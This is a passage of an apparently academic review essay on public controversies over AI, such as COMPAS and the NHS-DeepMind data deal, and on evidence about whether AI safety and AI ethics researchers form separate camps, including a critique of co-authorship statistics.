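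The COMPAS group's reasoning shows why so many answers described both a technical problem and a social one. Its members thought the software was only "the tip of the iceberg", because it carried the inequality of American society and the country's large prison population into technology. They reasoned that a technician may see a biased score as a small problem that a better model or a larger dataset would fix, but that a new dataset would leave those conditions in place. The dispute was about American courts, but policymakers in France and Britain had followed it closely because it showed how a public body could build discrimination into its own procedures.

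The group also objected that experts had dominated the COMPAS dispute and that it had a white middle-class bias. One participant asked for the participation strip to be chopped into small pieces to represent exclusion. Others interlocked the strips for power, and one spoke of writing "Columbus" on the cardboard. According to notes taken at the table, someone asked "Should we pull it down?" and then came a remark that the finished tower looked like a statue. The group toppled it, with the statues of the Black Lives Matter protests in mind. Gobbo and colleagues value such gestures because they let people express political points that are hard to put into words. The gestures are much better evidence of what the dispute meant to the participants than of what had happened in American courts.

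To the group at the NHS table, the narrow problem seemed easy to solve. Rules for sharing patients' data already existed when the hospital and DeepMind began working together in 2015, but the parties had not followed them. In 2017 the regulator found the NHS at fault, and not the company. The group thought it would be much harder to solve a larger problem that the case had brought to governments' attention, which was that private companies were gaining control over public data and profiting from it. The group also noted that a dispute among experts had become public, which gave patients some say in later NHS contracts with technology companies.

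All five groups judged that power lay with few actors, and the team reports that concern about the power of technology companies was the theme common to every dispute. The researchers had given the groups a scale for power and had opened the day with their own results, so the groups did not reach this view independently. Still, every group agreed on a double answer for at least one other scale, and none did so for power.

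Participants also thought that governments should consult the public in the middle of a controversy, because at the start only specialists can follow it and by the end the parties have hardened their positions. They observed that parties had used technical detail to avoid talking about effects on society.

### AI as a super-controversy

The British team used this work to develop the idea that AI is a super-controversy, a dispute that ties together technical claims, local troubles and structural problems of society. In the COMPAS case, the technical claim is that software can predict reoffending, the local trouble is what happened to defendants in particular courts, and the structural problem is racial inequality. Someone who disputes one of these is soon arguing about the others. Workshop participants made a similar point when they compared controversy to a Pandora's box, and the machine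 learning group illustrated it by spreading its plasticine over the other tables.

The idea of a super-controversy explains why a technical fix so rarely ends an argument about AI. But almost any dispute over AI seems to qualify, since every system has a technical basis, is used somewhere, and belongs to a society with problems. A super-controversy is also close to the boundless disputes that Venturini advises mapmakers to avoid. The more closely researchers link separate problems under the name of AI, the more they support the assumption Suchman criticises, that AI is a single thing.

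### From deep frictions to wide controversies

Between 2021 and 2023, the project put its question to experts in all four countries. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) find two kinds of answer. Many respondents described AI frictions, specific incidents where an AI system, a company or a deployment causes demonstrable trouble or meets opposition. Others named generative AI, and ChatGPT in particular, as controversial in general.

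The researchers compared the two by looking at which topics respondents connected with each friction or technology. If nearly everyone who mentions cameras in a school also mentions privacy and consent, the cameras have a few strong connections, and Poletti and colleagues call the controversy deep. If the people who mention ChatGPT divide their worries among 20 topics, from plagiarism to electricity use, each connection is weak, and the controversy is wide. In the Twitter study, "deep" and "wide" instead described the replies to a tweet. By that measure, "Stochastic Parrots", a dispute about language models, was the deepest of the five controversies.

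Poletti and colleagues see a turning point in public debate, as deep controversies decline and wide ones increase. They regret this because they think it is bad for democracy. A friction usually involves organised people with something definite at stake, such as the patients of a hospital, who can demand an answer from those in charge. Generative AI concerns everyone a little, so it is harder to say who should be accountable to whom.

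The timing allows for other explanations. The British consultation took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, so much of the evidence for a turn towards generative AI must come from later answers, many of them from other countries. Part of the change may be a difference between countries or groups of respondents. New technologies may also start with wide controversies and acquire deep ones as people use them. When Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, people who had been generally uneasy about generative AI had a specific regulator, company and decision to argue about. In 2021, before the public had taken up language models, British experts had already linked them to specific complaints about energy use, opaque data and the treatment of women in AI research.

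### Problems found at work

The French team looked for frictions among people who work with AI. Public participation usually means either a debate in which lay people try to foresee risks or a design exercise in which users help improve a product. In *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024) propose a third kind, in which participants work out what the problem is. They sorted French press coverage of AI into four genres, then asked 25 French practitioners to give accounts of AI from their own experience.

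*Accounting for AI problems from practice* (Gourlet and De Mourat, 2024) reports 17 problems drawn from practitioners' accounts. The médialab researchers also studied one project, Foncier Innovant, the French economics ministry's attempt to automate the land register. Staff worried about how their own work would change, who would maintain the system, how much the ministry was handing to outside contractors, and how anyone would evaluate the result. The maintenance of a land register would rarely make headlines, so a map of headlines would miss it. An inquiry among staff, however, can overlook harm to people outside the office.

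In a later project, reported in *Artificial Inquiries*, Alcaras, Ricci and colleagues (2025) studied the use of language models in people's jobs. They object to the habit of predicting a system's social effects from a technical analysis of it, because the effects may vary from one working situation to another.

### The missing subject

In its account of the British answers, Shaping AI mentions neither human extinction nor loss of control over advanced AI. AGI appears once, as a topic in the Twitter argument over machine learning. The workshop group's recorded comments on that argument are about the taking of personal data, regulators who lag behind and a public that knows too little. They barely mention the question that started the dispute, which was whether neural networks could lead to a general intelligence.

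The subject was fairly well known. Warnings about the future of AI were prominent on Crépel and Cardon's press map, and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, worked at Oxford. Geography therefore explains little, although the study did not cover the United States and China, so it left out most of the people who build the largest models. Timing explains only part of it. The consultation came before ChatGPT, but the workshop was held three months after its release, and participants discussed it there.

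The choice of respondents probably matters most. The team invited experts in "AI and society", a description that suits a scholar of surveillance better than someone who studies how to keep control of an advanced system. It also asked for controversies from the past ten years that others might have overlooked, so a respondent who feared extinction could reasonably have left it out, either because the danger was still to come or because newspapers had covered it heavily. We can't tell from the answers how many experts took the danger seriously, but we can tell that a sizeable network of informed people could describe at length what was wrong with AI and hardly mention extinction.

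Gobbo and colleagues write that the media often exaggerate AI's capacity to cause "existential harms", and that hype distracts from less spectacular damage. Many people in AI ethics make the same complaint, so the researchers are part of the dispute they study. Marres's 2015 argument allows for this, but it also means that readers have to count the researchers' standpoint among the things that shaped the result.

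### Whether controversy helps

Shaping AI began with the hope that more and better controversy would give the public a larger say. In 2025, Marres, Katzenbach, Munk and Anna Jobin introduced a journal issue on AI controversies with a more doubtful essay, subtitled "The controversy is not the situation". According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), they argue that public controversy can limit participation as well as widen it, and may conceal the social tensions behind it.

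*Shaping 21st Century AI*, the project's final report to its German funder, the DFG, describes one way this happens. As generative AI became prominent, technology companies adopted the language of controversy and presented themselves as central to AI's future, even when it came to criticism. A company that warns of its product's dangers also advertises the product's power and its own expertise, and may make it harder for activists, journalists and academics to be heard. A month after the workshop, the British team had already complained that Musk and other industry figures dominated the debate through the pause letter, though this description fits Musk better than the many academics who signed it.

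The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* raises a more basic objection, that elicitation may miss many people because it expects participants to offer reasoned criticism and become experts of a sort. Its evidence is 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube news videos from the French broadcaster TF1, posted between March 2022 and May 2024. The comments showed only weak signs of a public forming around AI, compared with electric vehicles, nuclear technology and climate change. Commenters mostly attacked elites and institutions, and treated AI as a symbol of institutional power. The argument draws on Ernesto Laclau, a theorist of populism, who held that people with unrelated grievances can unite against a common adversary without agreeing on what the dispute is about.

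Comments under one broadcaster's videos are a poor sample of the French public, and comment sections encourage quick insults more than considered views of machine learning. But no researcher had invited these people to comment, and like the experts in London, they were preoccupied with who holds power. The experts were thinking of technology companies, while the commenters were angry at elites and institutions, an anger that could easily extend to the experts themselves.

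## Whether AI safety and AI ethics form two camps

Crépel and Cardon divided press criticism of AI into criticism of robots and criticism of algorithms, and the experts whom Shaping AI consulted hardly mentioned extinction. Both results suggest that people who worry about AI belong to two camps, but neither study examined the camps. Most researchers who have done so come from outside controversy mapping. Some counted co-authorships, while others compared arguments or interviewed people about their work.

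### Who writes papers with whom

The largest count is by two computer scientists, Roytburg and Miller (2025). For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to check the papers that contained at least one of these terms and discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. In the version published in July 2026, the yearly count grows from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

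They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They scored each author the same way, combining all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide between AI safety and AI ethics is "not merely rhetorical but structural". Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this figure counts authors, not papers.

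Roytburg and Miller's safety category is broad enough to include terms such as "AI robustness", "explainability" and "prompt injection", so many of these safety researchers may be engineers who aren't particularly worried about catastrophe. The choice of conferences also matters. FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to AI ethics, supplied 1,349 of the papers. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), and its researchers often discuss their latest work in preprints and blog posts, which Roytburg and Miller left out.

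### What chance would produce

How impressive 83.1% is depends on the sizes of the two groups. If a share p of researchers works on safety, the rest work on ethics, and they all pair up at random, the share of pairs from the same field is

p² + (1 − p)²

With two equal groups this is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. With an 80/20 split it is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. With a 90/10 split it is 82%, which is almost what Roytburg and Miller found, although nobody in this example prefers their own field.

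Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 are pure safety and 1,003 are pure ethics. Because the groups are nearly equal in size, random pairing would put two authors from the same group together about 50.5% of the time. The observed figure is far higher.

However, another 2,328 of these authors, or 51%, are mixed. A pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Every collaboration between the fields must therefore involve a mixed author, and mixed authors must have been counted on one side or the other. The separate figures for the two fields fit this reading. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with each other, and ethics researchers 68.2%. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, there were therefore about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations,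 or 83.1%, stayed within a field. Chance would still give about 50%, since the two sides remain similar in size. But about half of the people counted in this figure have used the vocabulary of both fields, even if some of them used only a single term from the other list.

The method also makes co-authors look more alike, because the paper they share counts towards both their labels. Suppose two authors have three papers each, one of them written together, and every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. If the shared paper is about safety, an author is labelled as ethics only when both of their other papers are about ethics, which happens a quarter of the time. The two authors therefore get the same label (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, of the time, even though neither prefers one topic over the other.

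Roytburg and Miller tested their result against chance in two ways. They shuffled the labels among the authors while keeping the collaborations, and separately rewired the collaborations at random while keeping each author's number of them. They report that chance was very unlikely to produce their result in either test (p far below 0.01), but they don't report what percentage of collaborations were within the same field in these randomized versions. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a label and a shared paper, so it can't correct for the way sharing a paper automatically makes coauthors' labels more alike. The true preference for one's own field is probably smaller than comparing 83% with 50% suggests, though it is unlikely to disappear.

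For the links between the fields, they do give the percentages from the random comparisons, and these weaken their claim. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of these chains, compared with 86.4% when the labels were shuffled and 77.0% in the rewired network. A small number of prolific people connect this network regardless of how they are labelled.

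Distance is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But the figure was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, while for pairs of safety researchers it was 23.6%. By this measure AI ethics is hardly a camp, since its members are further from each other than from safety researchers.

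Co-authorship also can't show whether the fields are hostile. People mostly write papers with their supervisors, students and colleagues, so two departments on good terms may never publish together. It can't show why the fields are separate, either. Roytburg and Miller believe two arguments keep them apart. Critics of AI safety argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from people AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics complain that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Both arguments are common, but separate training and funding could produce the same co-authorship network without them.

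### The case against the binary

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the two camps are largely stereotypes. The stereotypical AI ethics camp believes that the problems are social, that the excitement about AI is unjustified, and that developers are responsible for what they build. The stereotypical AI safety camp, which the paper calls Alignment, believes that the problems are technical, that the excitement is justified, and that developers have limited control because companies and countries are competing.

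Many people fit neither description. They disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether publicly released models are dangerous, and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and an answer to one question does not settle the others. Bristow and colleagues also list groups that belong to neither camp, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and "e/acc", a movement that wants AI development to go faster. The researchers worry about what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which people adopt a whole set of opinions because their side holds them. To prevent this, they want people to say openly when they agree with the other side.

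Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how many people hold mixed views. They also concede much of the binary. They say people in AI safety generally expect someone to eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics consider this extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future. They call this disagreement "arguably one of the root differences", and it affects how urgent the problem seems and how much money people think it deserves.

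The names of the fields add to the confusion. Someone arrested by the police because of a biased system would reasonably call that a safety problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include most of AI ethics, but they find it in tension with the way safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

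People in AI safety also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected.

The evidence that views are varied is compatible with the evidence that co-authors cluster, because someone can hold very mixed opinions and still write only with immediate colleagues.

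### What people disagree about

If the camps differ mainly in what they expect to happen, new evidence might bring them together, but a difference in values would be harder to settle. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) examined this question using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Language models extracted the guests' 1,943 conclusions about AI and broke down the reasoning behind each into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if everything else were settled.

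In arguments about existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts and only 11.1% about values. Present facts were the subject of 38.6% of the claims in these arguments but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Arguments about jobs followed a similar pattern. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though there were too few conclusions to be sure.

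This study compares optimists with pessimists, a different division from AI ethics and AI safety. Pairing people who discuss the same topic would mostly miss disagreements about priorities, such as a critic's view that talk of extinction distracts from police surveillance. The result fits the disagreement about uncontrollable agents that Bristow and colleagues describe. It is weak evidence against their other claim, that AI safety tends towards utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while AI ethics gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

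In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) identified three debates that divide people over AI along lines other than safety versus ethics. People disagreed about whether to build AI from rules that experts write or let it learn from data, whether an AI system is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. The study drew on 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

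Bias and existential risk are both reasons for caution in the debate over speed, so AI ethics and AI safety are on the same side. Their opponents are people who emphasise the benefits of AI or consider moral questions outside their job. The interviewees did not treat the risks as separate either. Deepak, a data scientist, combined concerns about environmental damage and corporate power, and compared AI companies to the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold the finished cloth back to India. Anthis and colleagues suggest that concern about one risk may even strengthen concern about another, but their study could not test this. Such an effect would count against the complaint that attention to one risk distracts from others.

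The interviewees came from online events on LinkedIn, and most were managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers. Few of them probably belonged to either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. Someone who sells customer service software may see little importance in a division that matters a great deal to specialists competing for the same grants.

### How a community forms

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe how people come to belong to the AI safety community, which counting papers and sorting arguments leaves out. They call it an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from the study of existential risk, longtermism, and effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.

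Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to act ethically. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on web forums and takes a job building language models to reduce the risks. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members have posted. Ahmed and colleagues then examine four places where the AI safety community forms: forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The community also benefited from funding, including from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded many of its projects in 2022. It outlasted the collapse of his company later that year. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and still influence debates about AI.

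*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal for a code of research standards, credits this study with showing that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risk all thinking alike.

Most academic fields have prizes, careers advice and favourite books, so these alone do not make AI safety unusual. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth. According to the bibliography dblp, their article appeared in a special issue on "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", a title that suggests a critical view of the industry.

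The closest counterparts for AI ethics are narrower. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a self-study of the field's main conference, asked 60 participants for criticisms and suggestions, and 42 responded. They worried about the conference's relations with industry, government and older disciplines, and about how members treated one another. Most answers were mixed. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examines papers from FAccT and AIES to see what the field treats as an ethical question.

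These studies show that AI ethics also has a culture, internal quarrels and limits on what counts as a proper subject. But they do not trace how students get from a first book to a first job in the field, or who funded what. AI safety may look more like a camp partly because researchers have studied its recruitment more closely than that of AI ethics.

### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four responses to the tension between AI safety and AI ethics, including radical confrontation and disengagement. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence people take seriously, but it can also turn into personal attacks and drive newcomers away. People who disengage refuse to discuss the dispute and say they are just doing technical work, which avoids conflict but leaves crude stereotypes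 unchallenged.

In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides share a conference or a committee but keep separate agendas. Roytburg and Miller presented their paper at a conference founded to bring safety and ethics together, and complained that even its call for papers tended to put the two in separate tracks. Both sides remain visible, but problems they share can go unnoticed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which people set out what they cannot agree on and work together where they can, for example by testing a system or writing a standard. They recommend starting with shared problems. They leave aside the harder task of reconciling communities or moral outlooks, which they think would need sociological or anthropological research. To find shared problems, they compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and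 harms that had already occurred, while safety researchers wrote more about anticipating capabilities AI might develop. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance.

People concerned with the same topic may still want to solve different problems. Someone who has been refused a bank loan wants to know why and how to challenge the decision. A safety researcher may want to look inside a model to check whether it is concealing its aims. Both would call this transparency, but a tool that helps one may be useless to the other.
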